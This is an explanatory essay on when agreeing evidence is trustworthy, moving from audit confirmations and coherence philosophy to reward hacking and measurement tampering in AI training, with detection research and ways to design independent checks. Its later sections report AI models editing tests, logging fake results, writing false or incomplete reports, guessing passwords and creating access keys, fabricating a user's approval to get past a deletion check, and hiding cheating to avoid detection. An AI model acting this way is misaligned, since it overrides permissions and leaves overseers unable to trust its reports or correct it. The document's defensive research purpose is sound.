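Philosophers have studied the same problem by asking when agreement is evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to a 1946 book by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Lewis considered several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness's account is weak evidence alone, but together the accounts can be convincing, because a false witness could have told a huge number of other stories.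 Lewis wrote that unless the witnesses are telling the truth, "this agreement is highly unlikely".

This argument is weaker for a confirmation letter that already states the company's figure, because a careless customer who signs it automatically agrees with the company instead of giving one of a million possible wrong answers. Forms that leave the figure blank make e much smaller, since a careless customer would have to guess the company's exact figure, but they do little to reduce c.

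Lewis also saw that agreement can mislead when the sources are under common control. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) quotes his remark that otherwise liars would serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Olsson concludes that agreement is worth nothing when the reports depend entirely on one another, and that partial dependence reduces its value but doesn't eliminate it.

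Independent sources also need some credibility of their own. Olsson proved that, on the usual definition of independence, witnesses can't establish a story by agreeing if none of them has any credibility alone. The philosopher Laurence BonJour had argued in the 1980s that they could. In the formula, a worthless source would confirm the balance whether or not the money existed, so e is 1 and the factor is 1 for any number of sources. Bank statements that the company printed itself are close to this case.

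Olsson went further in his 2005 book *Against Coherence*, arguing that no measure of how well a set of reports fits together can guarantee that a better fit makes the reports more likely to be true, even with other things equal. The proof covers measures based only on the probabilities of what the reports claim. Huemer (2006) questions that restriction in a review of the book. He points out that one witness repeating an unlikely story is very different from several people telling it, although the claims are identical. An auditor faces the same difficulty, because five confirmation letters can contain the same words whether five banks or one manager wrote them.

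The debate over such measures continues, and *Why Coherence Matters* defends a new one as a particularly good indicator of truth. But an auditor can't use a measure of fit to find out who wrote the confirmation letters. Huemer notes that the philosophers Olsson criticises assume independence without justifying it. An auditor has to establish independence by finding out who controls each source.

### When the same source is better than a new one

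Two different sources are not always better than one source asked twice. Bovens and Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, and they developed their model in a 2003 book. In the model, an instrument works perfectly with probability *r*. Otherwise it gives random answers, which are positive with probability *a*.

Suppose that r is 20% and a is 10%. Two positive results from one instrument favour the hypothesis by a factor of 26. One positive result from each of two instruments favours it by only about 12. A broken instrument rarely says yes, so it would say yes twice only 1% of the time, and a second yes is good evidence that the instrument works. In general, two instruments are better only when

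(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1/2

This doesn't justify relying on a trustee who confirms the same balance every year, because a forger says yes every time rather than at random. As a approaches 1, the left side approaches zero, and two independent sources are always better. With r still at 20%, a second yes from the same source then leaves the factor at 1.25, while a yes from a separate source raises it to about 1.56.

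Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled an unreliable source as consistently biased in one direction. Under that assumption, the usual advice to vary the evidence holds when the choice is between completely independent and completely dependent sources. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, confirmed this in a more detailed model but found that when sources are partly dependent, making them slightly more independent sometimes weakens the evidence, even if they are probably reliable. They conclude that varying the evidence is only a useful rule of thumb.

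In one of their examples, someone asks a single source two different questions. The source is probably reliable but has an 8% chance of being biased towards yes. Each question is about a sign that appears a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The first yes raises the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 79%. The second lowers it to 67%, because a biased source is now a better explanation than two unusual pieces of good news. An auditor might reason the same way after hearing from one trustee that the money is safe, and then that it has also earned an exceptional return.

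### The objection that nobody can measure c

The strongest criticism of the formula is that its most important input, c, is a guess. Measuring c would require a fair sample of frauds, including undiscovered ones. An auditor who puts c at 0.1% can say that five matching letters are worth up to 1,000, while one who puts it at 90% can say they are worth 1.1. Neither could prove the other wrong, so the formula may only make a hunch look scientific.

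This is a good reason not to put a calculated probability of fraud in an audit report. But an auditor mostly needs to decide which evidence to collect, and a rough idea of c is often enough for that. The next table uses the same assumptions.

| c | Five sources that may share control | One outside source | All six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
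| 10% | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 50 | 56 |

The single outside source is better than the other five whenever c, the risk of fraud, is above 2%. An auditor who puts that risk at 10% and one who puts it at 90% should therefore choose the same check.

The ranking is even more stable if the auditor already has the five letters and can get one more source. A sixth source of the same kind would have an error rate of 5%. An outside source that is twice as likely to make an honest mistake is still the better choice unless c is below about one in 58 million.

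The ranking doesn't always hold. If a company sells to thousands of households, and the auditor has checked their names and addresses against public records, c may well be under 2%. Many letters could then be better evidence than one outside source. Cost also matters, as does the auditor's confidence that the outside source is independent of the company.

Engineers face a similar uncertainty when they install a second pump or signal in case the first fails, because one flood can disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such shared failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The most common method uses the β-factor, the share of failures that come from a common cause.

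Data on shared failures are scarce, so the international safety standard IEC 61508 lets engineers estimate the β-factor by answering a checklist about a system's design and operation (Govardhan Rao, 2026, *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*). The estimates are often too cautious, which can add unnecessary equipment and cost. The checklist can also miss the main problem, because the standard concentrates on design, while Govardhan Rao found that shared failures in railway safety records came mostly from the way people operated the equipment.

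Auditors could score c in the same rough way, by asking who supplied each address, who carried each letter, and which of the people answering depend on the company for income. A fraudster, unlike a flood, may learn the checklist and arrange a low score, so a low score is more believable if the company didn't know the questions in advance.

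## How AI training signals can be made to agree falsely

Unlike managers who forge a bank statement, an AI model can learn to produce false evidence without anyone deciding to deceive, because false evidence earned a high score during training.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rates each attempt, and training adjusts the model to produce more attempts like those that scored well. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts to fix a software bug, 30 fix it and 5 make the tests pass without fixing it. If all 35 get full marks, training makes both kinds of attempt more common. If faking the result is easier than fixing the bug, the fakes can eventually outnumber the real fixes.

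### Four measurements and one writer

For a programming task, developers might combine these four measurements:

| Measurement | What it should show | What the model may control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | Whether the program gives the right outputs | The test files and the software that runs them, if they sit in the model's workspace |
| Logs | What happened when the program ran | The program that writes the log |
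| The model's own report | What the model did and whether it worked | Every word |
| A judge model's score | Whether the work is good | The code, comments, logs and report that the judge reads |

Suppose a developer asks a model to stop a shop's software from refunding customers twice. The model could delete the failing test, make the program log "duplicate refund blocked" without blocking anything, and report that it has fixed the bug. A judge might notice this by studying the code, but if it relies on the test results, the log and the report, it will find that they agree, because the model wrote or changed all three. Satyam's auditors were in the same position when they compared forged invoices with forged bank statements.

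*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining tests with a judge model to train a model on software tasks. If a submission passed the tests, the judge examined both the code and the program that checked it for signs of reward hacking, and a successful hack earned zero. The developers also ran the tests in a separate environment. Judging only the passing submissions makes sense because any false success must be among them, but the judge still reads code that the model wrote.

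### Weak tests, changed tests and stolen answers

The term "reward hacking" covers several problems with different remedies. In one, a developer tests a function meant to add two numbers by checking that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A function that doubles the first number and ignores the second passes both tests, but returns 6 for 3 + 5. The test results are accurate, but the developer chose inadequate tests, and adding one for 3 + 5 would expose the function. A bank's truthful confirmation of a company's balance misleads an auditor in much the same way when the company has borrowed the money for one night.

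Editing a test file so that it always reports a pass is measurement tampering, the equivalent of Parmalat's forged bank letter. Adding more tests won't help if the model can edit those too.

A model can also copy the answer, for instance by taking a fix from a newer version of the software left on the machine. The tests then run properly and the program may work, but the score no longer measures whether the model can program. Published rates of reward hacking often combine these behaviours, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean a model often forges results.

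### Telling real success from fake success

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes early experiments on catching false agreement, run at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers created examples rather than training a model to tamper. Each example had a description of some events, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer hidden from the detector.

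Some examples were trusted, meaning they were simple enough for people to be confident that the measurements matched the truth. The rest were untrusted, and some of these were what the researchers called fake positives, where every measurement was positive although the desired outcome had not occurred. A detector had to tell them from real positives, where every measurement was positive and the outcome had occurred. Counting how many measurements agreed did not help, because they all agreed in both cases.

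The split is based on a common way of training. A model first learns to imitate people, whose actions the developers understand. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for results, and it may start doing things that nobody understands well enough to rule out tampering.

The researchers built four datasets:

| Dataset | Measurements | How all of them can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on a list in a short program: its shine, its hardness, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | Code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and alters the other two checks |
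| Generated stories | What an auditor would find by visiting a bank's website, phoning the bank, and reviewing transactions | An AI in the story deceives the auditor |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Unrelated editing instructions add similar features |
| Function correctness | Between five and ten tests of a program | A faulty program passes every test |

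In the stories, an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. In one, it must make $5 billion in two months and decides to fake the profit. It plans to copy the website of the company's bank, get a security certificate for the copy, send the auditor a deceptive email, and invent a network of transactions. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories in the dataset, predicted what the auditor would find, and supplied the "true" answer about the money. The measurements and the standard for checking them therefore came from the same source, a weakness that an auditor would recognise.

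The function dataset, by contrast, contains accurate results from weak tests. It shows how hard it is to spot a wrong program that passes, but it includes no cases where someone changed a test.

#### Looking inside the model

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the description. To predict that three checks will find a diamond, a model may have to work out whether the diamond is there. If so, its internal calculations contain the truth, even when the measurements don't. The researchers looked for it mainly with a probe, a small classifier that reads those calculations. They compared four techniques:

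- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a tampering attempt that partly failed, and the hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
- *Dirtiness probing* separates trusted positives from all untrusted positives, real and fake. It assumes that the fakes look less like the trusted examples than the real ones do.
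- *Probing after concept erasure* removes information about whether every measurement was positive, and then trains a probe on what remains, using the trusted examples.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model itself. It leaves out the untrusted examples with all-positive measurements when teaching the overall verdict, but still uses them to teach the individual measurements.

The first technique uses the same reasoning as an auditor who learns from botched forgeries. The researchers' post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* gives the example of two cameras watching a diamond. If an AI hacks only one, the two recordings will contradict each other. But the post also says that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail.

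The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues compared these with a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on the true answers. Their paper describes the gap inconsistently. According to the results section, no technique comes close to the ceiling, but according to a summary table and the closing discussion, the best ones nearly match it.

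Results on the other datasets were weaker. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some simple methods trained on the trusted examples did worse than guessing. Probing for tampering also did best on text properties, but was again well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no method was clearly better than the simplest ones.

#### Why a good score may not be good enough

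A detector that scores 0.93 can be a useful filter. In the diamond training data, 20% of the apparent successes were fake. Roger and colleagues chose a cut-off for their best detector without using the true answers, and only 3.8% of the fakes got past it. Even if the filter had thrown out half of the real successes, fakes would have made up only about 2% of the apparent successes that remained.

But those figures come from a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the fakes that get past the filter, so training makes that kind more common. A filter that misses 3.8% of fakes at the start may miss most of them later. The researchers did not test any detector against a model rewarded for evading it.

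The researchers' best technique needs examples in which tampering partly failed, but a model rewarded only for consistent results will produce fewer and fewer of those. The researchers suggest that developers could make such examples on purpose, but these may not resemble the model's own successful tampering.

In another experiment, researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would see inconsistencies or evidence of tampering. The notes broke the probe, apparently because it learned to predict whether an overseer would find evidence rather than whether tampering had happened. Such a detector would miss the most competent forgeries, since an overseer would find no evidence of them.

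### Later work on detection

Much of the later work belongs to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for answers that a model reaches by an unusual internal process. The research group EleutherAI trained models to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. Its detectors had to tell the two apart without labelled examples of the unreliable behaviour. *MAD research update* reported an average score of 0.95. *MAD research update 2* reported much worse detection on non-arithmetic tasks when the group switched models from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama still showed the trained behaviour, but its internal calculations for Alice and Bob were less distinct.

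Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a wide range of detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They thought the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not for high-stakes ones.

An adversary can disguise a model's internal calculations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) therefore uses influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples affect an output, instead of examining those calculations.

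Detecting false reports is similarly difficult. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, got openly available models to lie in 12 settings and then trained the same models to recognise their own lies. They scored each model by how often it correctly ranked a lie against an honest answer. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie seen in training, but it was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Developers mostly need help with the unfamiliar kinds, since they can often write an ordinary rule against a trick they already know.

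### What models have done

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, to look for cheating throughout training, defined as attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials.

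On a large group of programming environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. On the environments Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of these models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

The gap is more reassuring about how well these environments withstood cheating than about how the models behaved. The two rates cover different sets of environments, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable success rate. Even at 0.06%, a training run of a million episodes would include about 600 rewarded cases, each slightly reinforcing whatever the model did.

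#### Computer-use tasks

Training on graphical computer tasks went worse. Some tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, so training rewarded it for guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks with the same setup. Every model tried to guess the password every time, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of the tests.

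Anthropic also found models searching for answer files and tampering with the infrastructure of the container, the isolated computer in which a task runs. On new tasks that tested for such behaviour, Mythos 5.1 reward-hacked about 15% of the time. That figure includes looking for answers, so only some of it would count as changing a measurement.

An audit showed that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged hacking or had openings for it, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training until it could improve them. Anthropic had tested environments for such openings, but with older models that couldn't find all of the tricks, and it hadn't rechecked the older environments after improving its tests. A check that was adequate for one model may therefore fail for its successor on the same task.

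#### False reports and altered scores

Anthropic also measured how often a model's final report contradicted what it had done. The rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, down from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same environments. The test flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run the game.

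A report can also mislead by omission. In another test, Anthropic left the solution to a programming task where Mythos 5.1 could find it. 70.1% of the time, the model used the leaked answer without telling the user. Such code may well pass every test, so the test results and the report would agree, but the developer would still have the wrong idea of what the model could do.

One case from Anthropic's internal use resembles a forged confirmation. A safety check required the user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete something, and the model fabricated a quotation from the user giving that approval. The check failed because it accepted the model's account of what the user had said. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

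Models have also changed the score itself. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reports two cases, both in tests of dangerous capabilities, in which that model hacked the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. The notes don't give a rate. In another case, the model had a nearly perfect result that it had obviously obtained by cheating, but it submitted a less suspicious one, and its reasoning referred to avoiding detection.

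#### How the task affects the rate

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found the behavior in all three commercial coding agents it tested. The agents hacked far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although the benchmark had only 9 ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking fell over time.

Impossible tasks also create pressure to cheat. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public release, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

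The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discusses what appears to be the same test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of the "flag", the text that proves success, in the surrounding evaluation software. The post argues that Astra might have passed such tests even if it were only pretending to be well behaved.

OpenAI partly accepts this kind of objection. Six days after publication, it expanded the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should also consider how often the model recognises a test. The drop from 48% to zero is still good evidence that the two models behave differently in that situation, but it is weaker evidence about situations that don't look like tests.

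### Judges that make the same mistakes

Measurements can also agree falsely when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose a model is trained on scores from three separate judge models. It can't alter the scores, but all three judges give too much credit to confident writing. Training will make the model's answers more confident, and all three scores will rise whether or not the answers get better.

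Researchers have found this problem in reward models, which learn from human preferences to predict which answer people will prefer. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models so that a model in training would have to satisfy all of them. This reduced reward hacking, and it worked better when the reward models' training differed from an early stage rather than only in the last stage. Some reward hacking remained because all the reward models shared some errors.

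#### How many independent judges there really are

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap for judges that choose the better of two answers. They summarised it with the formula

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated and every judge counts fully. If ρ is 1, all the judges together count as one.

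The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) was much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but its errors had a correlation of 0.56, so it was equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

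If two judges are each wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8%, so when one judge is wrong, there is about a 60% chance that the other is too.

Some of the overlap may come from errors in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, three good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers hardly affected the correlation for the ten small judges. The same test would matter more for the leading models, because a few wrong reference answers could make up a large share of the 8% they seem to get wrong.

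Adding weaker judges made the errors more varied. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was worth about 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for a panel of three leading models from different companies, because adding judges that make different mistakes doesn't help much if they make too many.

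Choosing judges from different companies may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they had the same developer or basic design, and if they were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference by company among leading models, with an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three models from Google. The studies used different tasks and measures of overlap, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both suggest that better models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

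Even a different kind of judge may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised decision models, which are cheaper and faster at grading work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. This may have happened because all the judges read the criteria too literally or because the human graders followed unwritten conventions, but the study could not determine which.

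#### Judges that favour their own work

A judge and the model it scores may also be too closely related. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. Its title indicates that labelling a text as the judge's own or another's can bias the score.

Self-preference varies widely in size and even in direction. On a set of difficult questions called Arena Hard, *UDA* (2025) found that models scored their own answers from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

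AI judges can favour their own outputs even when they grade against a detailed list of criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) expressed this bias as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating self-preference. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly recognised as its own. Familiar wording did not fully explain the bias. Among the outputs whose wording was most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming, though only 1.03 for medical questions.

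Anthropic has a particular reason to check for this, since it uses Claude models to look for cheating by other Claude models. It gave Mythos 5.1 records of unacceptable behaviour and told it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told Claude was the author, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. The test isolates the effect of the label, so it would not reveal a blind spot that all Claude models share, because the judge would miss the problem under either label.

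In training, a judge often compares several attempts by the same model. If the judge scores every attempt 0.1 points too high, their ranking stays the same and the bias does little harm. A preference for attempts that resemble the judge's own writing is more serious because it changes which attempts win. Training then makes the model write more like the judge.

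## Designing a training signal with evidence the model cannot write

A developer who scores a model on tests, logs, reports and judges needs at least one measurement that the model can't write, alter or influence by persuasion. Auditors get such evidence by choosing an independent party, finding its address themselves and keeping the company from handling the reply. Developers can take similar steps. The example is again the coding agent that has to stop a shop's software from refunding customers twice. It is scored by visible tests, its log, its summary and a judge that reads the summary.

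### Grouping the measurements

The developer first lists each measurement and everything the agent could do to it, then looks for single actions that would make several measurements wrong at once.

Suppose the visible test tries to refund order 1001 twice and checks that the software refuses the second refund. The agent could write code that refuses a second refund only for order 1001. The test passes, and the log records a blocked refund. The summary reports that the test passes, and the judge gives the summary a high score. The agent hasn't lied or changed a test file, but all four measurements are misleading.

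| What the agent does | What it can make look good |
| --- | --- |
| Writes code that works only for the tested order | Tests, log, summary and judge |
| Edits the test file | Tests, and the summary and judge that rely on them |
| Makes the program log a refusal that never happened | Log, and the judge if the summary quotes it |
| Writes a false summary | Summary and judge |

The developer should count these four measurements as one source. By the common-control formula, their agreement multiplies the odds that the bug is fixed by at most 1/c, where c is the chance that an agent that hasn't fixed the bug has found such a shortcut.

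The list should also include whatever the agent can read. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that a coding agent in training found the correct fix by searching the project's record of past changes. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system that hides this record while the agent works and restores it if the tests need it. A separate component, which the agent can't modify, controls the agent's network access.

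### Adding a measurement from outside

For the refund bug, the easiest outside measurement is a set of hidden tests that runs on another machine after the agent has finished. The tests might cover a few hundred other orders, including some with partial returns or discount codes.

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden tests, and these were larger for smaller models.

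Where the tests run also matters. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers put the checking program into the agent's workspace only after the agent has exited, run it, and then delete it. The agent never sees the checker, but it could have altered the software that the checker will use. Running the checker on a separate machine avoids this.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated in *BenchShield* how much such isolation helps. They took 178 public benchmark tasks in which agents had tried to cheat, and worked out which routes each safeguard would have closed. Running the grader in a separate environment would have removed 82% to 95% of the exposure to four kinds of weakness, including answers the agent could read and grading files it could change. Blocking network access would have removed only about 2%. None of the safeguards would have helped where the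 grader counted an error as a pass, or where its tests were too weak to show that the agent had done the task.

Two cheats from the same study got full marks from an isolated grader. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. The agent submitted a file that switched off part of the check, and the grader rebuilt the project with that setting. In the other, the agent had to group the records in a telecom dataset that belonged together. It found the answer files in a public repository and converted them into the required format. The refund agent's developer should therefore accept only source code and use the developer's own copy of all the settings.

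Hidden tests can still be too weak. In three cases in *EvilGenie*, a coding agent passed the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that worked only because the test cases were badly chosen. So the developer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on tests, such as the payment processor's record of duplicate refunds in the month after the shop installs the fix. The record arrives too late to score the episode, but it could reveal a gap in the hidden tests.

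The developer can also pay an engineer to examine a random sample of fixes that passed everything. If the engineer examines 300 and finds no tampering, the true rate among passing fixes is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. This assumes the engineer would recognise tampering.

### Asking the judge for its own finding

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, show why a judge shouldn't start from the model's claim. They trained a small model on programming problems that it could cheat on by replacing the test function. In some runs, a judge model looked for cheating, and the small model lost points when it was flagged. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code was 5% without the judge and 29% with it. The share that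 printed test cases with reassuring labels rose from 5% to 21%, and a few answers printed "All tests passed!"

The judge was less accurate on cheating answers with these features. The correlations were weak, so no single phrase accounts for its failures.

An auditor's blank-form request makes the bank look up the figure itself, and a developer can similarly make a judge work out its own answer. For the refund bug, the judge would first see only the task and the changed code, without its comments or printed messages. It would have to state what happens when a customer asks twice for a refund on an order that isn't in the visible test. The developer would compare that answer with the agent's summary only after the judge had recorded it.

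*SkillForge* (2026) uses a partial version of this for customer support. The judge first extracts the essential action from a human expert's reply and then checks whether the agent's reply matches it. But the judge receives both replies at the start, so the agent's wording could influence how the judge reads the expert's reply. Using two separate requests would prevent that.

### Investigating a contradiction

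Suppose the agent reports that it fixed the bug, but a hidden test shows that order 2002 was refunded twice. Asking the agent to explain would repeat EY's mistake in 2016, when it took Citadelle's denial to Wirecard for an explanation. A model trained to produce convincing text will probably produce a convincing explanation, whether or not it is true.

The developer should instead save the files, leave the episode out of training for now, and rerun the code in a fresh environment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since an honest attempt can have a bug. The hidden test may also be wrong.

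Records that the agent can't edit are much more useful than its own account for working out what it did. Zheng and colleagues tried to determine whether an agent had used a weakness or had only worked on a task that contained one. With records from the computers running the evaluation, their system was right in 96% of the cases it decided, though it left about one in eight cases undecided. A language model that saw the transcript but not those records was right 36% of the time. The full check cost $5 to $10 per run. A simpler check of the records, which used no language model, took less than two minutes.

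If the cause is tampering, the developer has to block the method used and search earlier episodes for it, because training may have rewarded it many times before a check caught it.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Even when tests are hidden from the agent, if their results count towards the score, training favours any code that passes them, including code that exploits their gaps. The developer therefore needs some checks whose results never affect the score. For the refund agent, these could be the engineer's reviews and a further set of tests. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which one AI agent improves another, applies this strictly. The agent can ask for validation scores as it works, but the final test runs only once and gives it no feedback.

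A reserved check should also work differently from the ones used in training. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge model, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The tricks that fooled one judge mostly fooled the others too, so a reserved judge model is much weaker protection than a reserved test or a human reviewer.

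Developers can also accidentally include a check in the score that they meant to keep out of it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some developers try not to score this text because they want the model to keep revealing bad intentions there. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models.

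Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random inputs to the scoring system would probably have caught this. At a rate of 8%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one case. But an earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same review would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For rare leaks, the post suggests altering only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes. The developer of the refund agent could use this test on anything the score is supposed to ignore.

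### How often to check

Some checks are too expensive to run on every episode. To estimate how many are enough, suppose an honest success scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, undetected tampering scores 1, and detected tampering scores −L. If honest work succeeds with probability p, its average score is p. If the developer detects a fraction d of tampering, the average score for tampering is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−L) = 1 − d(1 + L)

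Tampering therefore pays when

d < (1 − p) ÷ (1 + L)

With p = 0.3 and L = 4, the break-even detection rate is 0.7 ÷ 5, or 14%. If checks miss half of the tampering in the episodes they examine, the developer has to check 28% of episodes, chosen at random after the agent has finished. The table gives the rate for other values.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
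| 10% | 90% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 8% | 4% |

A model is most likely to learn to tamper when honest work rarely succeeds. Wong and colleagues found that the model learned to cheat in every unmonitored run on a hard set of problems, where its initial success rate was 20%. It learned to cheat in 60% of runs on an easier set, where its initial success rate was 49%.

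False alarms limit how far a higher penalty can replace checking. If the checks also penalise 10% of honest successes, then with p = 0.3 and L = 4 the average score for honest work falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the break-even rate rises to 17%.

Checking 28% of the episodes in a million-episode training run means 280,000 checks, which is far too many for engineers but manageable for hidden tests. It makes sense to automate the frequent checks and use people to find out how much those checks miss. Planted opportunities to cheat also help measure this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes adding opportunities whose use a program can detect with certainty, so a developer can count how many of those cases the ordinary checks caught.

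#### Trying the formula on real training runs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used the same programming problems and varied how many passing answers they checked with the real tests. An honest success scored 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. On a scale where success is 1 and failure is 0, a detected cheat scores −1, so L is 1. If honest attempts succeed 20% to 35% of the time, the range Wong and colleagues report for these problems, the break-even rate is roughly 33% to 40%.

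Randomly checking 33% was at or below that level, and it failed to stop the cheating. By the last ten steps of training, about half of the answers were cheats. Li and colleagues then prioritized the problems where the fewest of the model's 16 attempts had passed. Training compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, so a cheat gains most where nearly all the others fail. Checking 33% this way nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps. Checking 20% was also enough, but cheating continued at 10%.

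They also tried a penalty equivalent to L = 4 while checking 10% of passing answers. Under the formula, the break-even checking rate is 13% to 16%, so cheating should still have been advantageous. Cheating fell to about 2% of answers for a while, then rose above 40% when training continued.

Checking more often than the break-even rate doesn't always stop cheating. With L = 4 and 40% of passing answers checked, cheating persisted in two runs that checked all of a problem's passing answers together, and in one of two runs that checked answers individually. One reason may be that training rescales the scores on each problem. With 16 attempts, no attempt can score more than 3.75 standard deviations below the average, however large the penalty.

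Cheating also survived in some runs where Li and colleagues checked every passing answer but scored a detected cheat the same as an honest failure. If every attempt on a problem is either a detected cheat or an honest failure, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A detected cheat should therefore score worse than an honest failure.

#### Frequent fines or heavy ones

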